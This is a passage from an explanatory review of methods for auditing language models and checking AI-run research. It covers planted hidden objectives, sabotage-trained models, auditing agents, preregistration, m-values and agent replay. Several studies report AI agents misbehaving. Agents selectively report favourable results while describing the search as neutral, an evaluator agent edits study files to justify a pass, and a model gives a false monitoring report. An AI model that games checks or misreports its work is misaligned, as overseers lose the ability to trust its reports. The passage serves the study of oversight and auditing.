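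However, sparse autoencoders also worked where the text search failed. For example, a researcher could start from a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe and follow the active features to the texts about reward models, even though the conversation mentioned neither AI nor training.

Knowing the answer made it harder to judge the techniques. The researchers could find out which sentences would have exposed the objective, but they had to guess whether a blinded auditor would have thought of them. Team 1's researcher had examined almost 200 features at the sentence's full stop before finding the right one. In hindsight, the word "behaviors" would have been a much better place to look. Marks and colleagues concluded that only more blinded experiments could show whether interpretability helps in realistic audits.

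### AI agents as auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start each run without that knowledge. Researchers can therefore repeat the game with different tools and compare the results. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an investigator agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

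According to Anthropic, single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. This resembles confirmation bias, and pooling may have helped because different agents fixated on different hypotheses. A success rate cannot show whether an agent dismissed contrary evidence or failed to think of a better hypothesis. The rates may also be somewhat too high because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent. Newer models may have been trained on the published solution, so researchers have to keep planting new answers.

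For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue.

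Interpretability tools helped the agent on some models but not others. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation and criticism of government. On the models with the strongest secrecy training, the tools made the agent slightly less successful on average.

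Some tools misled the agent. In one set of runs, it could read summaries of test conversations from another automated auditor, Petri. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. Another tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, caused models to confess to faults they did not have. The agent followed up these confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. An agent can therefore pick up a false expectation from its tools, even if nobody has told it what to look for.

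### Looking inside a model or asking it

An auditor may not need interpretability if the model outputs an explanation of its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when examining a model's internals adds useful information. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, price and other details. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, which used one to four of the facts. In one rule, for an AI system that may break its safety policy, the answer was "yes" if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

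The researchers trained a third of the copies to explain their decisions truthfully and a third to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts. The rest learned no explanations. An AI analyst then saw ten decisions by one copy and the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A second AI model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the second model's answers matched the copy's real decisions.

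| What the analyst saw | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching works backwards through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. It did better than asking the model by 3.3 percentage points when the model had learned no explanations, and by 5.6 points when the model gave false ones. Asking did better by 2.4 points when the explanations were truthful. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

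The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit over seeing only the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues found out why by examining the scores that several tools gave each fact. Relevance patching scores mostly reflected whether the rule used the fact, while logit lens scores mostly reflected which fact it was, so a car's brand might score high whether or not the rule used it. The sparse autoencoders were also limited because other researchers had trained them on the original model, before it learned any of these rules.

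Analysts that saw the false explanations named the decoy facts at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. They were about two points less accurate than analysts that saw only the decisions, a difference within the margin of error. The analysts that used relevance patching never saw the false explanations, so the experiment does not show whether evidence from inside the model would have led them to reject those explanations. Giving an analyst both would test this directly.

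### What planted answers leave open

Success rates depend heavily on how researchers plant the answer. In *AuditBench*, agents averaged a 51.3% success rate across tools on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder secrecy training. The average was 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger secrecy training. Nobody knows which kind more closely resembles a model that develops a bad objective on its own.

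Planted objectives are probably easier to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues noted that their training texts stated the hidden objective outright, whereas a natural objective might come from many sources, none of which mentions it. Sheshadri and colleagues added that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internals. Zhong and colleagues argued that easy cases are still informative, because a method that fails on a simple rule is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. By that argument, failures in these tests are more informative than successes.

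A model may barely show the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models against preregistered criteria. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the unaltered model's, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. An agent that correctly found little sign of the behaviour in one of the other six would be counted as having failed.

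#### Finding the answer is not the same as being unbiased

Most of these tests measure whether an auditor finds the planted behaviour, and they can leave its other claims unscored. In *AuditBench*, the agent submitted ten guesses and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, so an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compared two methods of getting models to describe their own planted behaviours. With one method, 59% of the responses confidently described a distinctive behaviour that did not match the planted one, and with the other, 29% did. Many of these errors did not lower the main score, because it counted a prompt as a success if any of five responses to it was correct.

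An auditor that finds every planted behaviour could still be biased, because an auditor that expects a problem will do well if there is always one to find. To measure the effect of expectation, researchers have to vary what the auditor expects or plant an answer that contradicts its expectation, as Novák and colleagues did when they changed the mass of the Higgs boson.

In a simple interpretability version, researchers could swap head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small with another head in the same layer that has a different function. The swap would leave the model's output unchanged. An agent that remembered the literature would expect to find a name mover at 9.9, but its experiments would show something else. If it still reported a name mover there, it would make the same mistake as a program that reports 125 GeV in every world.

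### Including models with nothing planted

A test in which every model has a planted behaviour can measure how often an auditor detects one, but measuring false alarms requires some unaltered models. Suppose an auditor detects 90% of planted behaviours but reports a hidden behaviour in 20% of models that have none. If half the models tested have a planted behaviour, 82% of the auditor's reports will be correct. If one model in 100 has a hidden behaviour, as might be the case outside the test, only 4% of its reports will be correct.

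In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five and wrote reports. A researcher who takes part in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which versions were saboteurs.

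The researcher classified all five versions correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each harmless version a probability below 50%. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left it out when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

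Two harmless models are too few to measure how often an auditor raises false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Anthropic had earlier used unaltered models to check a different agent, which writes tests for a named behaviour. In 88% of runs, the agent's tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. But that agent knew which behaviour to test for, so the figure does not measure how often an open-ended investigation would raise a false alarm.

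It is also hard to be sure that a model has no faults. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, one of the harmless versions gave a plainly false report when asked to monitor another AI system. Such a fault is real even though nobody planted it, so the organisers need to check unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms.

A network with random weights avoids this problem because it has learned nothing, but an agent that sees its output will recognise it immediately. A model given the same kind of training on harmless material is a more convincing control. Treutlein and colleagues came close to this with one of their two harmless versions, which they trained on made-up documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow. Like LIGO's analysts, the auditors should also know that some of the models may have nothing planted, but not how many, so that they have a reason to doubt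 their discoveries.

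## What has preregistration done in interpretability research?

Researchers can plant an answer only in a model they can alter. Preregistration doesn't require altering the model, and researchers used it in several interpretability studies in 2026. Many of their predictions failed, and they reported the failures, but in most cases readers cannot fully check that the plan was written before the results were known.

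### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested whether the activation space of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, curves more along directions that carry meaning. The model's activations at one layer form a list of 2,304 numbers, or a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The features of a sparse autoencoder are directions in that space.

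Holonomy is a way of measuring curvature. An arrow carried around a large loop on a globe without being turned ends up pointing in a new direction, which would not happen on a flat floor. Richards calculated the equivalent rotation around tiny loops in Gemma's activation space and divided it by the area of the loop.

Each loop lies in a plane defined by two directions. Richards predicted more holonomy in planes built from two features that were active on a text than in planes built from one active and one inactive feature. In the plan, Richards set 25% as the smallest difference that mattered. The prediction would count as corroborated if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above that threshold, falsified if the whole interval lay below it, inconclusive if the interval included it, and undefined if a fair comparison was impossible.

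The active planes had 26% less holonomy, with a confidence interval from 14% to 36% less. This falsified the prediction, but an effect of exactly zero could have received the same verdict because the plan had no separate category for a reversal. The direction of the reversal is well supported, though its size is less certain, since the interval includes reductions smaller than the 25% that Richards had said would matter. Another prediction, that holonomy would rise steadily from random planes to the most active ones, could not be evaluated because the random planes were too different from the others to match.

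Richards changed the plan once, before collecting the main data, after noticing that the estimate used to set the sample size came from the wrong point in the model. The correction used only data set aside for pilot work.

The registration does not explain the reversal. The active planes used the strongest pair of features available, so the result may reflect how strongly features fire rather than meaning. Richards later found that distortion of the directions as they travelled around the loop accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap.

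### Forty-two predictions about forgetting

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how a language model can learn a rule and then lose it. They trained small models (11.5 million parameters) on text from the web. At step 925 of training, one model correctly preferred "she" to "he" 94% of the time after phrases such as "Sue cried because". By step 3,500 its accuracy was near zero, although nobody had removed the relevant examples from the training text. The rule survived in models trained on simple synthetic stories. Li and Sreedhar argued that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough, and that otherwise a more common habit, here a general preference for "he", displaces it.

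The study registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. It also named seven falsifiers, which are results that would count against a whole group of claims, and two of them occurred.

The predictions about destroying the rule did best. When Li and Sreedhar changed every supporting "she" after a girl's name to "he" in the stories, the rule disappeared in all three training runs, as predicted. They also predicted that adding supporting sentences would restore the rule in the web-trained models, but it did not recover even at three times the density that sustains it in the stories. This triggered one falsifier. The paper's main conclusion, that such rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore, therefore rests partly on a failed prediction. One run triggered the other falsifier by ending at 77% accuracy, which contradicted a claim about every web-trained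 model.

Some of the unscoreable predictions would have looked like successes. A weaker edit to the stories also removed the rule in all three runs, but in two of them it damaged the model's choice between "a" and "an". Li and Sreedhar did not count this result because the plan required an edit to leave unrelated abilities intact. Other predictions left some room for judgement. One was that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise". They defined this as within 0.05 only when they came to score the prediction, though before they computed the verdict.

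Most of the registered predictions concerned the model's answers and output probabilities. The finding closest to ordinary interpretability came from an analysis that Li and Sreedhar designed after they knew the registered results, and which they labelled exploratory. In models that kept the rule, a single attention head in the last layer accounted for most of the preference for "she", while models that lost the rule had no such head.

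They also reserved three random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other random parts of training. They trained 18 models from these seeds and registered two predictions about them, but had not examined any of the models when they submitted the paper. Their rules allow them to score these predictions only once. For the other experiments, the rules prohibited adding seeds after reading a verdict.

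### Thresholds that could not fail

McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that networks differing only in their random starting point learn the same function but store it in different internal coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another network's activations less accurately than predicting their average would. After a single rotation of those activations, it worked almost as well as on its own network.

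McCann had set out to test whether a complete description of a tiny network that tracks nested brackets was correct. The plan contained four numerical thresholds, which McCann applied first to the original network and then to four others trained from different starting points.

| Test | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three passed |
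| Largest mean squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of removing a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original network missed the first threshold and passed the other three, but those three passes mean little. McCann had planned to describe the network independently but instead used its own weights as the description, so the weights matched by definition. The planned method of predicting patching effects gave a correlation of −0.22. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors.

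McCann pointed out that these passes were trivial and treated the comparisons between networks as the real tests. Most of those comparisons failed, and McCann proposed rotation as the explanation. The thresholds therefore revealed a discrepancy, but none of them tested whether rotation explained it. The same correction also worked on nine copies of a larger model, Pythia-70m, which is better evidence for the rotation claim.

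The paper calls a change in the training method its only deviation from the plan, but it also describes three others: the new description, the new prediction method, and a behavioural test with a tenth of the planned samples. A reader has to read the whole paper to find them all.

### How the dates can be checked

Cacioli (2026) registered the plan for *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* on the Open Science Framework, a public registry run by an outside organisation. This is the strongest kind of record among these studies. Cacioli predicted that language models space numbers internally by their ratios, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. Ratio spacing fitted better than even spacing at all 16 layers tested in both main models, although the plan required only nine. The models' ability to compare quantities matched this spacing less closely, and only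 one of them showed a humanlike pattern.

| Study | Main prediction | Record of the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Models space numbers by ratio | Outside registry | Supported |
| Richards | More holonomy in active planes | Public repository, later archived | Reversed |
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 separate predictions | Tagged version in a public repository | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscoreable |
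| Mahale | Acceptable settings lead to conflicting conclusions | Tagged version in the author's repository | Supported |
| McCann | Four thresholds | Earlier position piece, no dated record named | Mixed |

A version-control system such as Git stores successive versions of a project, and a tag marks one of them. The dates normally come from the author's own computer, and the author can change them or rewrite the history before publishing it. Richards also deposited the files in Zenodo, an outside archive, but that deposit holds the plan and the measurements together, so its date cannot show which came first.

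*Before the Word* (2026), a study of how small models represent names, discloses this weakness more openly than most papers. It describes its preregistration as an internal document frozen with a SHA-256 hash, not an entry in an outside registry. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The hash can prove when the file existed only if someone else recorded it at the time.

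Good labelling can make up for some of this. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks which analyses had frozen thresholds, which were added later but had a rule written before the result, which were exploratory and which were pilots. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), from outside interpretability, was stricter, and after one recorded deviation it downgraded every claim in the affected study to "descriptive only".

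Richards, McCann, Cacioli and Mahale are all sole authors, so none had a co-author who could confirm the order of events or keep results hidden from them. People who volunteer to register their plans may also be unusually careful. Nobody has compared these studies with similar unregistered ones, so their failed predictions do not show that registration reduced bias. In psychology, plain preregistration made little difference to the share of positive results.

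### Vaccaro's proposal

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argued that researchers should register experiments that treat AI agents as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. These experiments involve many defensible choices, and each attempt costs very little. To show how much such choices can change the result, she tested for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, across 2,430 combinations of nine models and different prompts, questions and outlier rules. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the opposite. A researcher could choose three models that agreed and present their agreement as a robust finding.

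Vaccaro proposed that a plan should record:

- the exact model versions, settings and computing budget, and the full text of every prompt
- how many prompts and models the researchers have already tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- how to handle refusals and malformed answers
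- every variation that will serve as a robustness check, with a commitment to report them all
- rules for changing the design in stages, such as lengthening the context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%
- which data and code the researchers will share, and a statement that data collection has not begun

A plan for an interpretability study would also have to name the components, the metric, the method of switching components off and the threshold for applying a label. Even then, it would cover only one analysis path. The metric was the most influential of Mahale's seven choices, but 59% of pairs of settings still led to different conclusions when it was held fixed. Vaccaro suggested that researchers could register the whole set of reasonable analyses and a rule for combining them. Mahale registered such a set and drafted an abstract for each outcome before running the analyses.

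### Trial runs that nobody recorded

The economist John Horton and colleagues objected that preregistration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replied that such experiments need preregistration because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. But the low cost also weakens preregistration. An interpretability agent could test a hundred combinations of prompts and metrics, choose the one that supports its hypothesis, register it and run it again. The second run would succeed because the model has not changed.

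An outside registry would not reveal this, because it dates the plan but does not record what came before. Publishing the code would not reveal it either, because the code normally covers only the final analysis. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot work. Mahale disclosed a small trial, run before the plan was final, which had shown that some metrics would discard far more circuits than others. A dishonest researcher can leave such trials out, although making a false statement on the record carries some risk.

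Agents make disclosure easier to enforce because the software that runs their experiments can log every one automatically. The log has to include abandoned attempts, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Even then, the log won't include experiments that a person or another agent ran elsewhere. For example, anyone can download GPT-2 Small and try an experiment before the official log begins.

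A stronger safeguard is to test the prediction on something created after the researchers registered it. Fresh prompts are the easiest option, but they mainly protect against chance results. Mahale's results suggest that they would probably not reveal that an analyst had picked a favourable metric.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with rules for which future models qualify, and run the final test on the first qualifying model released after registration. The rules must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a model qualifies.

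Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models, a setup that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next 73.9% of the time for reviews and 72.7% for diaries. The researchers then registered their own experiment. Of seven setups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six failed to do so on the next one, Grok 4.20.

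The remaining failures look less worrying on the diary task, because the 27% that carried over is no more than chance would produce. A setup counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the later day at least 53 times in 100, and coin flips would do that about 31% of the time.

This approach suits general claims about language models. Researchers cannot test a claim about head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small on the next model released, because that model will have different heads. They can instead train new copies of a small model from new random seeds. Each of Li and Sreedhar's runs took about half an hour on one graphics processor, but retraining a leading commercial model to check a result would be far too expensive.

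New copies also make the prediction harder to state. In Li and Sreedhar's models, the same head did not always carry the preference for "she", and McCann's results suggest that directions differ even more. A plan therefore has to identify a component by a measurable property, such as having the largest effect on the answer, rather than by its number.

### What blinding would add

Blinding can protect a study when researchers have to change the registered plan. *Before the Word* replaced a planned comparison when a stopping rule took effect, after the group sizes were known but before the main measurements. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers grade automated explanations, made one change between a trial run and the full run. Such changes are effectively blind if the researchers had not seen the relevant results, but readers have to trust the researchers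 about that. A key holder who released the results after the change could confirm that the researchers had not seen them earlier.

Blinding also helps with labels and tolerances that a plan leaves vague, such as what counts as "within noise".

However, only a dated plan can show which hypothesis came first. After the reversal, Richards suggested that features that often fire strongly together may lie along smoother parts of the model's geometry, and the registration shows that this was not the original prediction. Blinding also does not stop a researcher from running ten studies and publishing one. If the researcher had registered all ten, an outside registry would at least show that the other nine had been planned.

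Neither preregistration nor blind analysis would have fixed McCann's trivial tests, which would have passed regardless of what the analyst knew or had written down. Both methods can also fail if the analyst does trial runs on a public model. A key holder can hide the result within a study, but can't stop the analyst from downloading the same model and measuring it separately.

*Natural Ungrokking* comes closest to combining preregistration with blind analysis. Li and Sreedhar registered predictions about networks that they had not examined and that nobody else could download. They still held the files, so readers have to trust that they did not look. The protection would be stronger if someone else had trained the networks and withheld them until the analysis was fixed.

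## How can a study that was not blinded be checked afterwards?

Readers can still check a study that had neither a key holder nor a registered plan, and this is easier when an agent ran the study than when a person did. An agent's log can include every metric it tried and the reason it gave for each choice, whereas a person who tries twelve metrics over a month and reports one seldom keeps a record of the other eleven. Researchers can also restart the agent from the same instructions, with no memory of its first attempt, to see whether it makes the same choices, which they can't do with a person who already knows the result.

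### Comparing a result with the alternatives

Miao and colleagues proposed a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses would have given. (The m stands for "multiverse".) A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and gives the chance of a result at least this extreme in new data if there were no effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

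m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

Suppose there are 200 acceptable analyses and a researcher reports a strongly negative estimate. Only 4 of the 200 give an estimate at least as negative, so the smaller probability is 4/200, or 0.02, and the m-value is twice that, or 0.04. The formula doubles the probability because an unusually positive estimate would have been just as suspicious. If researchers picked acceptable analyses at random, about 5% of their reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

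Collecting the acceptable analyses is the difficult part, and Miao and colleagues had agents do it. For the question about immigration and welfare, they added 20 runs with no stated belief to the 40 with opposing beliefs. The 60 runs produced roughly 6,000 statistical models, of which 4,392 passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The runs cost about $100, and the same collection can be used to check every claim about that question.

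Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that the 42 human teams reported. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses, and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

They took this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess may have a more innocent cause, because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. An unusual method can give an unusual result even if nobody chose the method to get that result. An analyst who corrects a mistake that everyone else makes will also get a small m-value.

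The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents sample. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with a different agent, Codex, 93% of the human reports stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. Changing the agents' instructions could matter more. *Inference after coding agents* points out that adding agents with extreme views against immigration would bring in more negative estimates. The same strongly negative report would then look ordinary.

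Belief prompts may also no longer produce much variety. *Inference after coding agents* repeated the belief-prompt experiment on immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again followed its assigned beliefs, but none of the 80 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna was assigned a belief produced a significant result supporting that belief. The original finding may therefore not hold for current models, at least with those prompts.

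### Replaying the agent

The economists proposed a different check, which measures whether an agent picks an analysis more often when its result looks good. It has four steps:

1. Take the analysis that the agent reported, with its code and its p-value, *u*.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the code on each.
3. Separate the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is *u* or lower, from the rest.
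4. Restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with its original instructions, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.

Let *a* be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent repeats its choice, and *b* the share of the others. The selection multiplier is

λ = a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

and the corrected p-value is λ × u. An agent that ignores the results will repeat its choice equally often on both kinds of subsample, which makes λ equal to 1 and leaves the p-value unchanged.

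In one test, the economists posed as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank and told GPT-6-Luna that they wanted to open a policy brief with the most compelling finding. The agent reported that countries with more immigrants showed less support for government help for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. When restarted, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. This gave a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding remained significant.

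The agent's log showed that it had run the same regression on six welfare questions and picked this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Yet the agent had described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". The record of what an agent ran is more reliable than its explanation of why it ran it. The m-value of 0.23 would not have exposed the selection either, because many of the analyses other agents tried gave estimates at least as negative.

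#### How often agents select

Selection varied greatly with the model and the task. The economists simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. They then gave GPT-6-Luna real data from a study of workplace wellness, after shuffling who had received the treatment so that any effect it found would be false. It reported a significant result for all 34 shuffled versions. Correcting GPT-6-Luna's p-values reduced its rate of false findings to 5.1% in the simulated trials and 5.9% across three real data sets.

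Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently with data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and jobs in fast-food restaurants. When the economists asked for the most statistically compelling finding, it declined to choose on that basis, explaining that the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. Its multiplier was almost exactly 1. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its runs, so it might have been more careful because it recognised the data. But when the economists masked the names, scales and dates, the multiplier was only 1.01. A model that passes this check on one study can fail it on another, so researchers would have to repeat the check for each study.

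#### What replay costs

Replay can take thousands of runs; the economists used 3,000 for GPT-6-Luna's analysis of the minimum wage. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again, which left nothing to estimate. Replay also detects fewer real effects than a plan written in advance. When the employment programme had a modest real effect, a test chosen beforehand found it 79% of the time, while the corrected test found a significant effect 50% of the time.

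The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and behaves similarly on a subsample and on the full data. It also assumes that the user did not reword the request after seeing a result, because nobody can rerun the user's decisions.

Agents sometimes correct their own p-values for the number of tests they ran, but this is a poor substitute for replay. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses of the minimum wage data and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

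### Adapting these methods to model internals

Miao's team and the economists worked with surveys, trials and similar data. For interpretability, the m-value would be the easier of the two methods to adapt, because Mahale's 7,561 acceptable circuits are already a set of alternatives. The formula would work unchanged for a numerical claim, such as how much patching head 9.9 affects the answer, if every analysis expresses the effect on the same scale. A claim in words can't be ranked as more or less extreme, so researchers could instead report the share of acceptable analyses that lead to the same statement. In Mahale's study, that share was 41% for the most common statement.

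Replay needs independent units to sample, which in interpretability would usually be prompts, but Mahale found that changing the sample of prompts hardly altered the conclusions. Suppose an agent prefers a metric because it makes a head look like a name mover, and the metric does so on almost any set of prompts. The agent will then pick that metric every time, and the multiplier will be close to 1 even though the choice was biased. Replay detects agents that take advantage of chance, so it would be more useful for studies with few prompts, or for claims that researchers test on copies of a model trained from different random seeds.

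### Rerunning the study

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a tool for checking completed interpretability studies. It runs on Claude Code and receives a study's plan, code, data and report. It uses checklists to assess whether the conclusions fit the results, whether the study can be repeated, and whether the findings extend to new data or another model. The part that repeats the study receives the plan and code but not the report, so it has no reported result to match. A separate agent then compares the new results with the reported ones.

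Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 studies. In ten, an AI agent tried to reproduce a published finding, such as the Mary and John circuit. In another ten, an agent explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. Over 90% of the studies had at least one failure of reproducibility, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, which covers mismatches between plan, code, results and conclusions.

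These rates do not mean that most of the conclusions were wrong. A single failed item counted as a failure, an item passed only if MechEvalAgent passed it in all three runs, and the checklists included lesser faults such as repeated code. The most common coherence failure was a missing measure of statistical uncertainty.

Some failures were more serious. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported its account of the Mary and John task, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published work. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

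Both of these mistakes favoured the hypothesis, as we would expect from confirmation bias. A third seems to be carelessness, because it made the result look worse. An agent studying acronyms calculated a score of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without disclosing that it had left out the rest. The full data gave 0.72.

Three members of the team also assessed the studies by hand, which took an average of 2.2 hours each. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the three people had missed. One of the 20 problems that only people found was a report that presented a neuron's effect on a single translation task as its effect across all tasks.

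MechEvalAgent and the human assessors agreed on more than 80% of the checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Only one person, from the team that built the tool, assessed each study, so the exact figures are less certain than the large drop.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, or played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. Bai and colleagues responded by tightening the instructions, limiting file access and recording every change.

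Rerunning a study also cannot reveal analyses that an agent tried and deleted. To detect these, an evaluator needs the complete log as well as the finished study.

### Trying to refute the claim

A checker can also look for evidence against a conclusion. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) proposed that agents should do this routinely, and that a result should count as incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. They conceded that scientists have always known they should test their claims this way. But these tests took time, and researchers under pressure to publish often gained more from another paper than from another check. An agent can produce a critical analysis as easily as a supporting one, with almost no effort from the researcher, so researchers have less excuse for omitting it. Fa and Culjak also proposed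 that journals require a runnable version of each analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute it.

In a demonstration of how easily agents can support either side, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no relation. The first found a small but significant relation (p = 0.0006) and the second found none (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than these p-values suggest. The first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. The second agent's confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, so it included the first agent's estimate. A critic could have pointed out that the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect.

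Fa and Culjak cite a working system, POPPER, which designs tests that could disprove a hypothesis and combines the results while limiting false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it tests hypotheses only against existing databases, and Fa and Culjak argue that further analysis of the same data cannot settle a question that needs a new experiment. Interpretability researchers can often run one immediately, so this proposal may suit them better than the scientists it was written for.

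Agents that study model internals already test their own hypotheses, with mixed results. Khan and colleagues' agent sometimes designed tests that its hypothesis was very unlikely to fail. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had tools for disproving its explanations but mostly reworded the explanations instead. An agent asked to attack its own conclusion may therefore attack it weakly and make it look stronger than it is. Fa and Culjak did not test whether their proposal reduces errors.

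A refutation attempt is more informative if the critic first names a rival explanation and an experiment for which it and the original explanation predict different results. Forcing component A to 1 in the tiny two-component model was such a test, because it ruled out the circuit containing only B. A separate agent, with no stake in the original answer, is more likely to propose a test like this.

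### Bias in human checkers

A person who reviews an agent's work usually sees its conclusion first, which can affect the review. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to check answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The 48 questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

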